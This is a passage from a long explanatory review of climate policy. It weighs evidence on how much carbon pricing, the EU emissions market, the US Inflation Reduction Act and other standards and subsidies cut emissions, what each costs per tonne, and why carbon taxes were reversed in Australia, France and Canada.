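An earlier review of 37 studies, Green's *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* (2021), found that carbon pricing cut emissions by 0% to 2% a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues describe the cuts they found, of 5% to 21%, as substantially larger. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing their total cuts with Green's annual rates.

Suppose a country's power stations would have emitted 100 million tonnes a year for eight years, and a carbon price lowers that to 90 million from the first year. The meta-analysis would record a cut of 10%. Dividing that by eight gives 1.25% a year, which makes the price sound like a failure, although it still avoids 80 million of the 800 million tonnes.

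Green converted the total cuts estimated for several schemes into annual rates. Estimates that British Columbia's scheme cut emissions by 5% to 15% between 2008 and 2015 work out to a little less than 2% a year at most. Bayer and Aklin's estimate that the EU market cut emissions by 3.8% between 2008 and 2016 works out to about 0.5% a year. That 3.8% is a share of all EU emissions, but the market covers only around 40% of them, so the emissions it covers fell by nearly 10% over the same period as a result.

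Green's range of 0% to 2% a year adds up to a cut of 0% to 16% over eight years, close to the meta-analysis's corrected range of 4% to 15%. The conversion is rough because the studies cover different periods and Green did not divide every estimate by the number of years it covered. For example, Green's annual figures include a 6.3% cut from Sweden's carbon tax, which is how far emissions were below the expected level in an average year.

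Some differences remain. None of Green's single-country studies concerned China, whereas 35 of the 80 articles in the meta-analysis did, and the Chinese results raise its average. Green also gives more weight to leakage, which occurs when a carbon price moves emissions elsewhere instead of preventing them. One study found that RGGI cut emissions by 8.8 million tonnes a year in its member states, but that emissions in surrounding states rose by 4.5 million, which offset about half of the reduction. Leakage can also distort measurement, because a study that used the surrounding states as its comparison group would count their increase as part of the reduction RGGI achieved.

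The two reviews differ most in their criteria for success. Green's benchmark was the 45% cut in global emissions between 2010 and 2030 needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, and a one-off cut of 7% or 10% in the covered sectors is small by comparison.

### The EU market before and after prices rose

Neither review had much evidence on high prices. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found fewer than ten studies of schemes with an average price above $30, all from Sweden and the Japanese regions of Tokyo and Saitama. The EU market has since provided a better test, as its allowances rose from an average of about €25 in 2019 and 2020 to more than €80 in 2022 and 2023, according to *The Evolution of Technology Portfolios and Firm Profitability* (2026).

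*The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) compares plants in the carbon market with similar plants that are too small to have to pay for their carbon. For plants that burn fuel, the size threshold is 20 megawatts of heat input. France, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK also collect emissions data from many of the smaller plants, so Bogachev and Venmans could match each plant in the market with up to three outside it that were in the same country and had similar emissions. Relative to these, plants in the market cut their emissions by about 12% in 2008–2012, 18% in 2013–2020 and 41% in 2021–2023.

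The 41% includes cuts from earlier years, so the high prices do not account for all of it. If emissions were already 18% below the comparison, they had to fall by a further 28% to reach 41%. That is still a large change in a few years, and it happened while the price more than tripled.

Other researchers estimated the missing baseline differently. In *Mission accomplished?*, Eslahi, Creti and Sanin (2026) used electricity demand, temperature, fuel prices and other factors to predict power-station emissions. IÉSEG's *Has the European carbon market really reduced emissions from the electricity sector?* gives that study's results by period. Bogachev and Venmans report two synthetic-control estimates, one by Bayer and Aklin and one by Biancalani and others.

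| Comparison | Emissions studied | Estimated cut |
|---|---|---|
| Similar plants outside the market | Industrial plants in four countries, mostly smaller ones | 12% in 2008–2012, 18% in 2013–2020, 41% in 2021–2023 |
| Emissions predicted from demand, weather and fuel prices | Power stations in 24 countries | No clear effect in 2005–2007, 12% in 2008–2012, 19% in 2013–2020 |
| A mix of European sectors outside the market (Bayer and Aklin) | All covered sectors | 10% on average in 2005–2016, 20–25% by 2016 |
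| A mix of seven countries outside Europe (Biancalani and others) | Industrial emissions | 15% on average, about 35% by 2020 |

Each method has a weakness. Sectors outside the market, such as farming, don't face the same foreign competition as factories, and countries outside Europe have climate policies of their own. The prediction for power stations takes wind and solar output as given, so it misses any cuts from wind farms built because of the carbon price. Even so, all the methods show that the effect grew over time.

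The comparison of plants inside and outside the carbon market could understate or overstate the cut in emissions. After 2015 all four governments introduced policies that affected plants outside the market more, which makes the carbon price look weaker than it would against no policy. But if customers moved their orders to those plants, the comparison overstates the cut. It also leaves out the largest steelworks and cement works because no similar plants exist outside the market, although the larger plants in the sample cut emissions slightly more than the smaller ones.

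The dispute continues over heavy industry. *Signal without response*, by economists at the insurer Allianz, argues that the carbon market has cut emissions substantially in the power sector but not in industry, because free allowances have shielded more than 90% of industrial emissions from direct carbon costs. In the two-plant example, free permits left the cuts unchanged, but the EU now ties free allocation to production. A factory that makes more steel receives more allowances, so the scheme subsidizes output, as a performance standard does.

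Willemaers (2025), in *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions*, found that after the EU tightened its allocation rules in 2021, plants that lost ten percentage points more of their free allocation later emitted about 3.5% less. According to the European Commission, free allowances still covered nearly half of the emissions from power stations and industrial plants in the market in 2024. Free allocation therefore weakened the incentive from the €80 price at many large factories, and results from smaller plants may be a poor guide to how those factories respond.

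### Large breaks in emissions

Studies of one policy at a time cannot easily compare carbon prices with rules and subsidies. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) tried to make this comparison by working back from emissions to policies. They used machine learning to search for sudden, lasting falls in the emissions of 41 countries between 2000 and 2020, relative to other countries and after allowing for income, population and weather. They searched electricity, industry, buildings and transport separately, then checked an OECD database of about 1,500 policies to see what each government had introduced or tightened around the time of each fall.

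The study found 69 breaks in emissions, with an average cut of 19.4%, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. About 70% of the matched breaks coincided with two or more policies. Most instruments were associated with larger cuts in combination than alone. In buildings, for instance, bans and phase-outs were associated with cuts of about 32% as part of a mix and 13% on their own. The exception was taxation, defined to include fuel taxes, carbon taxes and emissions trading, which did about as well or better alone in every sector.

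The pattern varied by sector. In rich countries, pricing alone accounted for 43% of the successful cases in industry but only 9% in buildings, where rules alone and subsidies alone each accounted for 27%. This fits the argument that landlords and households respond less to a carbon price than companies do. In electricity, rules alone accounted for a third of the successes in rich countries and subsidies alone for none. In poorer countries, subsidies alone accounted for two-thirds of the successes in electricity and pricing for none. However, the study found only ten breaks in electricity emissions across all countries. OECD's *What works* (2025) attributes the weak results of pricing there partly to low prices.

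These percentages show what share of the successes involved each instrument, not how often each instrument succeeded. The database contains 270 cases of standards and mandates and 116 of carbon pricing, so rules would be involved in more successes even if they were no more effective than pricing.

Matching by date is also weak evidence of cause. If 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector in each country would get about one every three years, so a window of a few years around any date would usually contain one. When several policies arrive together, the method cannot separate their effects. Britain's power sector had breaks in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price for power stations. Earlier researchers gave that price most of the credit, but Britain had also tightened air pollution limits, subsidised renewable power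 and announced the end of coal power.

The effects of overlapping policies are also hard to separate in China. Its industrial emissions fell below their expected level in 2016, after the pilot carbon markets began but just as the government reduced fossil fuel subsidies. Stechemesser and colleagues note that studies of the pilots often leave out the subsidy cuts. The 13.1% reduction that the meta-analysis attributes to the pilots may therefore include some of the effect of those cuts.

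Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies* objected mainly that the method misses small or gradual cuts. It could detect only cuts above a threshold, which ranged from 4.5% to 13% depending on the case. Michael Grubb of University College London said that this left out thousands of smaller efforts and the way they build on each other. Robin Lamboll of Imperial College London pointed out that most climate policies work slowly, by changing the efficiency of new equipment. A fuel-economy standard affects only new cars, so it would rarely cause a sudden drop in emissions, even if it eventually halved emissions from driving. The method therefore favours instruments that affect existing equipment, such as a fuel tax, which may partly explain why taxation did well in the analysis.

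Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026) studied slower effects in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, relating the number of climate policies in 43 countries to emissions per unit of economic output. They estimated that all these policies together had lowered emissions by 3.1 billion tonnes in 2022 and by 27.5 billion tonnes since 2000, compared with a total of 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes from the 63 breaks. In their tests, economic instruments, which include public investment as well as carbon prices, had stronger effects than regulation.

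They also found faster progress in countries that specialised in a few types of instrument, which seems to contradict the finding about mixes. Both could be true, since a country can specialise overall and still combine a tax with a subsidy for cars. But a count of policies is weak evidence of what causes progress, because governments may find it easier to pass climate laws where emissions per unit of output are already falling.

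### Observed investment and modelled emissions under the IRA

Researchers have observed investment under the IRA but have only modelled the law's effect on emissions. Clean energy investment in the United States rose by 64% between 2022 and 2024, according to records of actual projects and purchases in Bistline and Venkatesh's *Impacts of the U.S. Inflation Reduction Act on Energy System Investments*. Some of that rise may have happened without the law, because investment in solar power, batteries and electric cars was already growing. Bistline and Venkatesh saw a clear break from the earlier trend in newer technologies such as clean hydrogen and carbon capture, but this was in announced investment, which companies can cancel.

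*Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act and One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Bistline, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed deployment up to the middle of 2025 and projections from many models. Across the studies, the models projected that the IRA would roughly double the cut in emissions by 2035, for example from 15% without the law to about 30% with it. They also projected that it would double investment in clean electricity over a decade.

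A comparison like the one for the EU market is hard to make here. The tax credits applied in every state at once, which left no part of the country without them to compare against. Many of the factories and power plants the law supported also take longer to build than the law was fully in force.

The effect of the OBBBA is also a projection. In the models that Bistline and colleagues reviewed, it moves emissions and power-sector investment back towards where they would have been without the IRA. But investment stays near the top of its historical range, because solar, wind and batteries are competitive without the credits and demand for electricity is rising. If that is right, the credits were paying for a lot of construction that would have happened anyway.

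Estimates of the damage also depend on which policies they include. REPEAT (2025), a modelling project led from Princeton University, treated the budget law separately from the Trump administration's plans to repeal greenhouse gas rules, fuel-economy standards and efficiency rules. *The Economic, Consumer Cost, and Pollution Impacts of Recent Federal Energy Policy* (Orvis and O'Brien, 2026) modelled the budget law together with other recent federal decisions, so its totals do not measure the loss of the subsidies alone. A year after the repeal, the Roosevelt Institute's *Where America’s Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) concluded that the budget law alone had done less damage than it could have, but that the law and the administration's support for fossil fuels had together made earlier emissions goals harder to reach.

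### What the evidence leaves open about deep cuts

Climate targets require emissions to fall close to zero, but most measured cuts are between 5% and 20%. Those cuts are probably a poor guide to further cuts, since a power company can switch from coal to gas only once. The EU's 41% is the best evidence that a high price keeps cutting emissions, but it covers three years and mostly smaller plants. Sweden has charged high prices for much longer, yet the studies Green reviewed disagree widely, and several found little or no effect.

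Repeating past successes would not be enough to meet the Paris Agreement's targets. Stechemesser and colleagues calculated that one more emissions break of average size in every sector of all 41 countries before 2030 would close 26% of the gap between projected emissions and those targets. Breaks as large as the best on record would close 41%.

Comparison groups also hide the benefit that supporters of industrial policy care about most. Germany's subsidies made solar panels cheaper for every country. A study that compared German emissions with those of its neighbours would subtract the neighbours' gains from Germany's and could find almost no effect, even if the subsidies had cut emissions worldwide. Carbon prices have a similar hidden benefit. A study of British firms from 2005 to 2012, cited by Bogachev and Venmans, found that the EU market had not reduced their emissions but had raised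 their research spending by 20% to 30%. If that research later yields a cheaper way to make steel or cement, plants outside the market will adopt it too, and a comparison with plants inside it will miss the cuts that both groups make.

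## What each instrument costs per tonne

Analysts disagree even more about what emissions cuts cost than about how large they were. For the IRA alone, published estimates range from under $50 to $600 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Part of that range reflects disagreement about how well the law worked, but much of it comes from analysts counting different things as the cost.

### Resource cost, treasury cost and consumer cost

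The resource cost of a policy is the extra equipment, fuel and labour that cleaner production takes, excluding money that only changes hands. The treasury cost is what the government spends or the tax revenue it forgoes. The consumer cost is the change in people's bills.

In the earlier example, a megawatt-hour costs $45 from wind, $35 from gas and $30 from coal. Suppose wind receives a $30 credit per megawatt-hour. If wind displaces gas power, which emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, society spends an extra $10 and the treasury spends $30. That is $25 a tonne for society and $75 for the treasury. If wind displaces coal power, which emits one tonne, the figures are $15 and $30 a tonne.

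Developers would have built some wind farms without the credit. If only half of the subsidised output is extra, the treasury pays for two megawatt-hours to get one more, and its cost per tonne doubles. The resource cost per tonne stays the same, because society would have paid to build the other half anyway.

| Wind displaces | Resource cost per tonne | Treasury cost, all output additional | Treasury cost, half additional |
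|---|---|---|---|
| Gas power | $25 | $75 | $150 |
| Coal power | $15 | $30 | $60 |

Payments to the other wind farms still do some harm, because the government has to raise the money. Goulder and colleagues estimated that each extra dollar of income tax does 86 cents of harm. At that rate, raising $150 to avoid one tonne would do a further $129 of harm. Estimates of resource cost usually leave this harm out.

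Bills can move in the opposite direction from resource cost. A carbon tax of $40 a tonne adds $16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour of gas power. If gas plants set the market price, customers pay about $16 more for every megawatt-hour, including those from wind and nuclear plants, and most of that money goes to the government or to the owners of clean plants. A credit tends to lower power prices even when it raises the cost of producing electricity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Costs Come First in a Reset Climate Agenda*, which is critical of the IRA, predicts that the end of the credits under the OBBBA will raise electricity prices but lower resource costs.

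Resource cost is the right figure to compare with climate damage. A legislature with a fixed budget also has reason to look at treasury cost, which determines how many tonnes of abatement the budget will buy.

### Why estimates for the IRA lie so far apart

Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram (2023), in *Economic Implications of the Climate Provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act*, estimated the resource cost of the law's power-sector credits. They ran US-REGEN, a detailed model of the American energy system, with and without the law up to 2050, and added up the extra public and private spending on power plants, storage, grids, fuel and maintenance. The total was between $420 billion and $570 billion, depending on the discount rate, for 9.4 billion tonnes of emissions avoided, or $45 to $61 a tonne. They discounted future costs but not future emissions cuts. Discounting both raises the figure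 to between $88 and $94 a tonne.

The highest estimate, about $600 a tonne, comes from *The Abatement Costs of the IRA Energy Subsidies Are Rising*, by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. It divides the added cost to the treasury over ten years by the emissions avoided in the same period. Energy subsidies for 2025 to 2034 would cost about $1.2 trillion under the IRA and $124 billion without it, and R Street expected the law to avoid 1.8 billion tonnes. A similar calculation for the electricity credits alone gives $208 a tonne.

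The ten-year window makes subsidies look expensive because clean plants keep running after it closes. Suppose a solar farm receives a $30 million investment credit and avoids 80,000 tonnes a year. If it opens two years before the window ends, the treasury appears to pay $188 a tonne. Over the farm's 25-year life, the treasury pays $15 a tonne. The cutoff matters a great deal in R Street's figures, where 79% of the avoided emissions fall in the last three years.

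The 1.8 billion tonnes is also uncertain. In 2023 the US Energy Information Administration projected that the law would avoid 3.1 billion tonnes, which would lower R Street's overall figure to $336 a tonne. R Street got 1.8 billion by comparing the agency's 2025 forecast, which included the IRA, with its 2023 forecast without the law, because there was no newer forecast without it. This method attributes every change in the outlook over those two years to the law, including changes in fuel prices and technology costs. R Street calls the result an approximation.

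Better accounting would not settle the dispute over how much clean energy would have been built without the subsidies. In the 2023 runs of US-REGEN, the United States adds 51 gigawatts of clean capacity a year with the IRA and 27 without it, so over half would have been built anyway. The Federation of American Scientists cites an analysis that puts that share at 80% to 90% for IRA-backed clean energy. In the gas example, a share that high would raise the treasury's cost from $75 a tonne to between $375 and $750.

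The R Street Institute argues that permits and grid connections limit construction more than money does. It adds that almost half of new wind capacity in 2024 came from replacing turbines at existing wind farms. Investment figures also suggest that much of the spending was not additional. Even if the law caused the whole 64% rise in investment between 2022 and 2024, about 60% of the 2024 total would have happened without it, unless investment would otherwise have fallen.

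The cost per tonne of subsidising electric cars depends heavily on how many buyers would have bought one anyway. In US-REGEN, the law raises electric cars' share of new car sales in 2030 from 32% to 44%, so 73% of buyers would have bought one without it. Paying every buyer $7,500 therefore costs $27,500 for each additional car. If such a car avoids 50 tonnes over its life, the treasury pays $550 a tonne, compared with $150 if every sale were additional. Published estimates vary even more. Bistline and colleagues cite $95 a tonne for the car credits and charger subsidies combined, while the Federation of American Scientists gives $1,626 for the car subsidy.

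The law's other credits also vary widely in cost per tonne, so an average for the whole law hides large differences. In *Climate Policy Reform Options in 2025*, Bistline and colleagues collected estimates of $129 to $418 a tonne for capturing carbon dioxide and gave a figure of $750 for clean hydrogen, which counts the cost to the treasury.

Higher public spending can accompany a lower resource cost. In the 2023 study, the scenario with the highest public spending, $1.19 trillion by 2031, had the lowest resource cost, at $36 to $49 a tonne. The scenario with the lowest spending, $365 billion, had the highest resource cost, at $61 to $87 a tonne, because it assumed high interest rates and expensive equipment. The comparison is imperfect because the high-spending scenario also included emissions standards for power stations.

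All the resource costs for the power credits are below the central estimates of climate damage the study used, which run from $120 to $400 a tonne for 2030, so the credits probably did more good than harm. The Federation of American Scientists concludes the opposite, partly by citing treasury costs, which count money that only changes hands. It also argues that Congress should have taken a modelled cost of $83 a tonne as a warning before passing the law. That argument holds only if the estimate of damage is low, such as the $42 the Obama administration used.

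### Tax, standard and subsidy in electricity

A subsidy can be worth having even if it costs much more than the alternative. The 2023 study by Bistline and colleagues also modelled a carbon price that produced the same power-sector emissions as the IRA in every year, reaching 68% below the 2005 level in 2035. The resource cost was about $10 a tonne under the carbon price, compared with $45 to $61 under the IRA.

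The carbon price was cheaper because it moved power generation from coal to gas, which the IRA's credits gave nobody a reason to do. In 2035 gas supplied 34% of electricity under the carbon price, compared with 18% under the IRA. Coal supplied 4% under the carbon price and 11% under the IRA, some of it with carbon capture. Wind and solar together supplied 32% under the carbon price and 41% under the IRA. Customers would still have preferred the credits, because generating a megawatt-hour in 2035 cost them $52 with the credits and $62 with the carbon price.

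In *Carbon Pricing, Clean Electricity Standards, and Clean Electricity Subsidies*, Borenstein and Kellogg (2022) found a much smaller advantage for a carbon tax over a clean electricity standard. They used 2019 data on the running costs and emissions of 2,345 fossil fuel generating units. In their simulation, clean power replaces all but the most expensive tenth of this generation over 15 years, and that tenth remains to keep the grid reliable. Both policies add clean power at the same pace, so they differ only in which fossil plants close first.

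Let c be a plant's running cost per megawatt-hour, e its emissions per megawatt-hour and R the cost of clean power. A carbon tax of τ closes the plant when

c + τe > R.

A clean electricity standard works like an equal charge t on all fossil power, and closes the plant when

c + t > R.

Suppose clean power costs $64. A coal plant costs $45 to run, including fuel and maintenance, and a gas plant costs $30. As the standard tightens, the coal plant closes when the charge passes $19 and the gas plant when it passes $34. The carbon tax closes them in the same order, at $19 and $85 a tonne. If more expensive fuel raises the gas plant's cost to $50, the standard closes the gas plant first, at $14, and the coal plant at $19. The tax still closes the coal plant first, at $19 a tonne, and the gas plant at $35.

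The simulation showed the same pattern. With gas at its 2019 price of $2.89 per million British thermal units, the dirtiest plants were mostly also the most expensive to run, and total emissions during the transition were only 2.2% higher under the standard than under the tax. With gas at $6, they were 41.4% higher. The gap stayed small when gas cost less than about $3.50.

This result is compatible with the large gap in US-REGEN. Borenstein and Kellogg fix the amount of clean power, whereas Bistline and colleagues fix emissions, so less clean power is built under their carbon price. A country that wants a modest cut in emissions soon can save a lot by switching from coal to gas. A country that plans to replace nearly all its fossil power must build clean plants under any policy, so it gains less from a tax.

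The choice still matters for bills and public budgets. In Borenstein and Kellogg's simulation, the tax raises $391 billion over the 15 years and leads to the highest wholesale power prices. The standard raises nothing, and at first it pushes prices below what they would be with no policy. By the end, the standard and the tax produce the same price. A subsidy closes plants in the same order as the standard but keeps prices lower throughout, and the treasury pays for it.

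Economists usually count it against subsidies that they keep power prices low, which encourages waste. Borenstein and Kellogg reply that American utilities already charge households an average of $80 a megawatt-hour above the wholesale price, largely to pay for wires and other fixed costs. Suppose a household pays $120 for a megawatt-hour of gas power that costs $40 to generate. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, the emissions do $40 of harm, so the full cost of using another megawatt-hour is $80. The household already pays $40 more than that, and a carbon tax would widen the gap. It would also discourage people from replacing petrol cars and gas boilers with electric ones. In the University of Chicago's *Could Clean Energy Tax Credits Be More Effective Than a Carbon Price*, Kellogg concludes that standards and credits might be more efficient than a carbon price in practice.

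Bistline and colleagues object that the evidence on overpricing relies on old, low estimates of climate damage and covers only households. If a tonne does $300 of damage, the same megawatt-hour costs society $160 and the household pays too little. They also point out that overpricing is worst in a few regions, while federal credits apply everywhere. A utility could avoid overpricing by charging a fixed monthly fee for its wires, and a carbon tax would then regain its advantage. So the argument for subsidies is strong where utilities overcharge heavily and nobody will reform their tariffs.

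Actual standards are often narrower than the simulated one, which treats all clean power alike. Many state standards count only renewable power, and some reserve part of the requirement for solar. According to the Federation of American Scientists, complying with the general requirement in Mid-Atlantic states cost $11 to $66 a tonne in 2025, while the solar portion cost $70 to $831.

### Adding a carbon fee or a standard to the IRA

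Governments rarely set climate policy from scratch. *Climate Policy Reform Options in 2025* used US-REGEN to test changes to US policy with the IRA already in place. Besides the modest carbon fee described earlier, Bistline and colleagues tested a clean electricity standard that reached 100% by 2040, with tradable credits and partial credit for cleaner fossil plants. They measured resource cost against a scenario in which Congress repealed the IRA's climate provisions and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dropped its proposed rules for vehicles and power stations.

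| Policy | Emissions in 2035, compared with 2005 | Resource cost per tonne | Net treasury cost, 2026–2035 | Household energy bill in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the IRA, no EPA rules | 36% lower | – | $70 billion | $3,900 |
| IRA without the EPA rules | 42% lower | $69 | $1,330 billion | $3,790 |
| IRA with the EPA rules | 49% lower | $43 | $1,570 billion | $3,770 |
| The same, with electricity credits 50% larger | 51% lower | $50 | $2,100 billion | $3,730 |
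| The same, with a clean electricity standard | 52% lower | $59 | $1,790 billion | $3,730 |
| The same, with a carbon fee | 62% lower | $25 | $1,420 billion | $3,800 |
| Carbon fee, EPA rules and only the IRA's electricity credits | 57% lower | $18 | $180 billion | $3,930 |

The treasury column is net of fee revenue and leaves out the law's direct spending. The resource costs are averages for each whole package, so they understate the difference between adding the fee and adding the standard. Adding the fee lowers the average from $43 to $25 a tonne, so the extra cuts must cost less than $25. Adding the standard instead raises the average to $59, so its extra cuts must cost more than $59.

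The fee does better partly because it covers industry and fuels as well as electricity, and because it discourages coal more than gas. Before either the fee or the standard takes effect, the credits and rules will have brought about many of the cheap cuts in the power sector. Power companies then have to make the expensive remaining cuts to meet a standard that requires entirely clean power.

Regulation costs less elsewhere in the table. Adding the EPA's rules to the IRA lowers the average cost from $69 to $43 a tonne, so the cuts the rules add must cost less than $43 a tonne. The power station rule accounts for much of the drop, because it targets coal, where cuts are cheap. The rules also cost the treasury another $240 billion, because they lead more people to claim the credits.

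Average household bills differ little between the policies. The fee adds $30 a year to the average bill under current law, and the gap between the highest and lowest bills is $200. But the fee exempts petrol for motorists, and the bills exclude the taxes that pay for the credits. The fee's low cost also depends on the model's assumption that cheap biofuels and carbon removal will be available on a scale the United States has not yet reached.

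These figures all leave out the benefit of a subsidy making clean technology cheaper for later buyers. Bistline and colleagues examined that benefit in a separate model of the whole economy. When the model left it out, the best policy was a carbon tax with no clean energy subsidy. A subsidy did better than a tax only when learning from production lowered costs strongly.

### Fuel-economy rules and a fuel tax

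The gap between regulation and pricing is much wider for cars. *Should a vehicle fuel economy standard be combined* (Karplus, Paltsev and colleagues, 2013) compared a fuel-economy standard with a fuel tax that saved the same amount of petrol. It used a model of the world economy with 16 regions and 24 sectors, plus added data on American cars, their age and how far people drive them. The standard cost at least six to fourteen times as much as the tax. Marginal Revolution's *CAFE Standards are Extremely Inefficient* (2013) quotes Karplus describing the tax as roughly 45 cents for each dollar of petrol.

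The standard applies only to new cars, so it doesn't affect the 230 million passenger vehicles already on American roads, as Gardner Web's *Study* notes. If drivers replace one car in fifteen each year, a rule that makes new cars use 15% less petrol saves only about 1% in its first year, whereas a tax that leads everybody to drive 5% less saves 5% at once. To match the tax's total, the rule has to require large improvements in each new car, and the last improvements are the most expensive. Karplus and Paltsev, in *The Economic, Energy, and GHG Emissions Impacts*, tested targets that rose by 3% to 6% a year and found that the average cost increased non-linearly as the targets became stricter.

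A clean electricity standard avoids most of this problem because it affects every existing power station from the start. Its main shortcoming is that it gives customers less reason to save electricity than a carbon price does. Borenstein and Kellogg assumed that customers would not respond to prices, so the small cost gap they found excludes any such savings. Driving less is one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions from cars, and a fuel-economy rule slightly discourages it by making each mile cheaper.

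Karplus and colleagues found that combining the rule with a cap on national emissions raised the cost of meeting the cap, as the extra rule did in the two-plant example. The exception was a case with cheap, low-carbon biofuels, in which the cap alone encouraged enough change that the rule had no effect.

The six-to-fourteen ratio probably overstates the gap today. Models of this kind assume that buyers already weigh fuel savings correctly, so they leave out any benefit from the rule correcting buyers' mistakes. This model also assumed that a plug-in hybrid cost 30% more than an ordinary car. Batteries have become much cheaper since then, so a rule that leads people to buy electric cars now requires less extra spending. The rule still gives owners of older cars no reason to drive less.

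## Whether carbon prices can be enacted and kept

A petrol tax may save fuel at a fraction of the cost of a fuel-economy rule, but the US Congress last raised the federal petrol tax in 1993, and in 2007 it tightened the fuel-economy rule instead. Sceptics of carbon pricing expect most legislatures to make the same choice and voters to punish those that choose a carbon price. Events in Australia, France and Canada are good evidence for this view, although far more governments have adopted a carbon price than have abandoned one.

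### Why sceptics expect resistance

Jesse Jenkins (2014), in *Political economy constraints on carbon pricing policies*, treats politics as a limit on how high a carbon price can go. He reviewed surveys of what Americans would pay to address climate change and found that the amounts would support only a low price. For example, a household that causes 20 tonnes of emissions a year and will pay at most an extra $200 a year will oppose any price above $10 a tonne, unless it gets money back.

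Industry also limits carbon pricing, because the owners of coal mines, refineries and old power stations could lose much of the value of their assets and are far better organised than the scattered people who would gain.

In *The Trouble with Carbon Pricing* (2020), the political scientists Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes blame economists for designing a policy without regard to these politics. They argue that a carbon price has visible costs and benefits that are hard to see, so opponents can always campaign on fuel bills. Mildenberger's book *Carbon Captured* adds that polluting industries have allies on both the right, where business owners influence parties, and the left, where industrial unions do. A change of government therefore doesn't remove the industries' influence. Mildenberger and Stokes would begin with public investment and standards.

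Jenkins concludes, less drastically, that if politics holds the price down, the textbook policy is no longer the best one available, and a low price may do more good if the government spends the revenue on further cuts. In the two-plant example, a $10 tax cuts emissions by only about 13 tonnes of the 80 the government wants. If the government used the revenue to pay the plants for each tonne they cut, it could afford about $29 a tonne, allowing for the revenue it loses as emissions fall. Including the $10 of tax avoided, each plant would gain nearly $39 from every tonne it cut, and together they would cut about 52 tonnes. The government would have to know what each plant would have emitted otherwise, which a plain tax doesn't require.

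The sceptics' theory therefore predicts that carbon prices will either stay low or provoke a backlash when they rise. The Waxman-Markey bill never reached a vote in the Senate, which fits this prediction, but a single bill can fail for many reasons. Laws that took effect and were later scrapped are more informative, because voters had experienced them.

### Reversals in Australia, France and Canada

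| | Australia, 2014 | France, 2018 | Canada, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Repealed the whole carbon price | Cancelled planned increases in the carbon tax on fuels | Set the consumer fuel charge to zero |
| Price per tonne | A$24.15 in its last year | €44.60, due to reach €55 in January 2019 | C$80, due to reach C$170 by 2030 |
| Use of revenue | More than half to households, as tax cuts and higher benefits | Mostly the general budget | About 90% to households, as rebates |
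| Party conflict | The opposition fought an election on repeal | Protesters had no party behind them | The opposition campaigned on repeal, and the governing party then gave way |

Australia's carbon price took effect in July 2012 under Julia Gillard, the Labor prime minister, who had promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax. A few hundred large emitters paid it, and the law exempted petrol for motorists, so households noticed it mainly in their electricity bills. The Treasury expected the price to cost the average household A$9.90 a week and the accompanying tax cuts and benefits to be worth A$10.10. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election and repealed the price in July 2014. His government kept most of the household compensation, so the compensation gave voters little reason to defend the price.

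France raised its carbon tax from €7 a tonne in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018, while oil prices were also climbing. The government planned to add about 6.5 cents to the tax on a litre of diesel in January 2019. About half of this was carbon tax and the rest came from a separate policy of ending diesel's tax advantage over petrol, but drivers had no reason to distinguish the two. President Emmanuel Macron had also just abolished most of the tax on wealth, which made the fuel tax look like a transfer from commuters to the rich. In November 2018 protesters in yellow safety vests blocked roads across the country, and within weeks the government cancelled the increase, though it kept the carbon tax at €44.60.

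Canada's government took more care with the revenue. In 2024 the federal charge added 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol and about 15 cents to a cubic metre of natural gas. An Ontario family with two children that bought 2,000 litres of petrol and 2,200 cubic metres of gas in a year paid about C$690 directly and received C$1,120 in rebates. That left it about C$430 ahead before counting the higher prices of other goods. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, nevertheless campaigned against the charge using Abbott's old slogan. In October 2023 the Liberal government exempted heating oil for three years, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces and gave every other region a reason to ask for an exemption. Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March 2025, ended the consumer charge from 1 April and won an election four weeks later. British Columbia ended its own consumer carbon tax on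 the same day as the federal charge, after nearly 17 years.

The level of the price alone cannot explain these reversals. Australia's was worth less than €20 a tonne, while Sweden, where governments of both left and right have kept the tax since 1991, charges €138. Returning the money did not protect the price in Australia or Canada either. In both countries, a major party made repeal its central promise. Inflation had also made Canadians sensitive to the price of fuel by the time Poilievre's campaign gained support. France had no such party, but fuel costs had risen suddenly and many people already thought the government unfair. There are too few cases, and too many things changed at once, to say how much each factor mattered.

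### What people believe about rebates

Economists had hoped that returning the revenue in equal payments would win voters over, since most households would receive more than they paid. *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (Douenne and Fabre, 2022) reports a survey of 3,002 people in France in February and March 2019, soon after the Yellow Vest protests began. Respondents were asked about a carbon tax of €50 a tonne on fuels, with all the revenue returned equally, about €110 a year for each adult. Douenne and Fabre estimated that about 70% of households would gain, but only about 14% of respondents thought their own household would, and only one in ten approved of the policy.

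Douenne and Fabre then gave respondents a personal estimate of whether their household would gain or lose, and told them it was right five times out of six. Many who learned that they would probably gain still expected to lose, and opponents of the tax were the most likely to dismiss an estimate that they would gain. But among people the estimate persuaded, support rose by roughly 50 percentage points. Respondents also doubted that the tax would reduce emissions or spare the poor. All these attitudes would probably have been less negative in a calmer year.

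The same three concerns appear in other countries. In *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries that produce over 70% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Support for a climate policy depended mainly on whether people thought it would cut emissions, whether it would hurt poorer households, and whether their own household would lose. In the high-income countries, just over a third supported a carbon tax with cash transfers, compared with more than half for a programme of green infrastructure. Support for a ban on new petrol and diesel cars was between the two. Support for all three policies was higher in middle-income countries.

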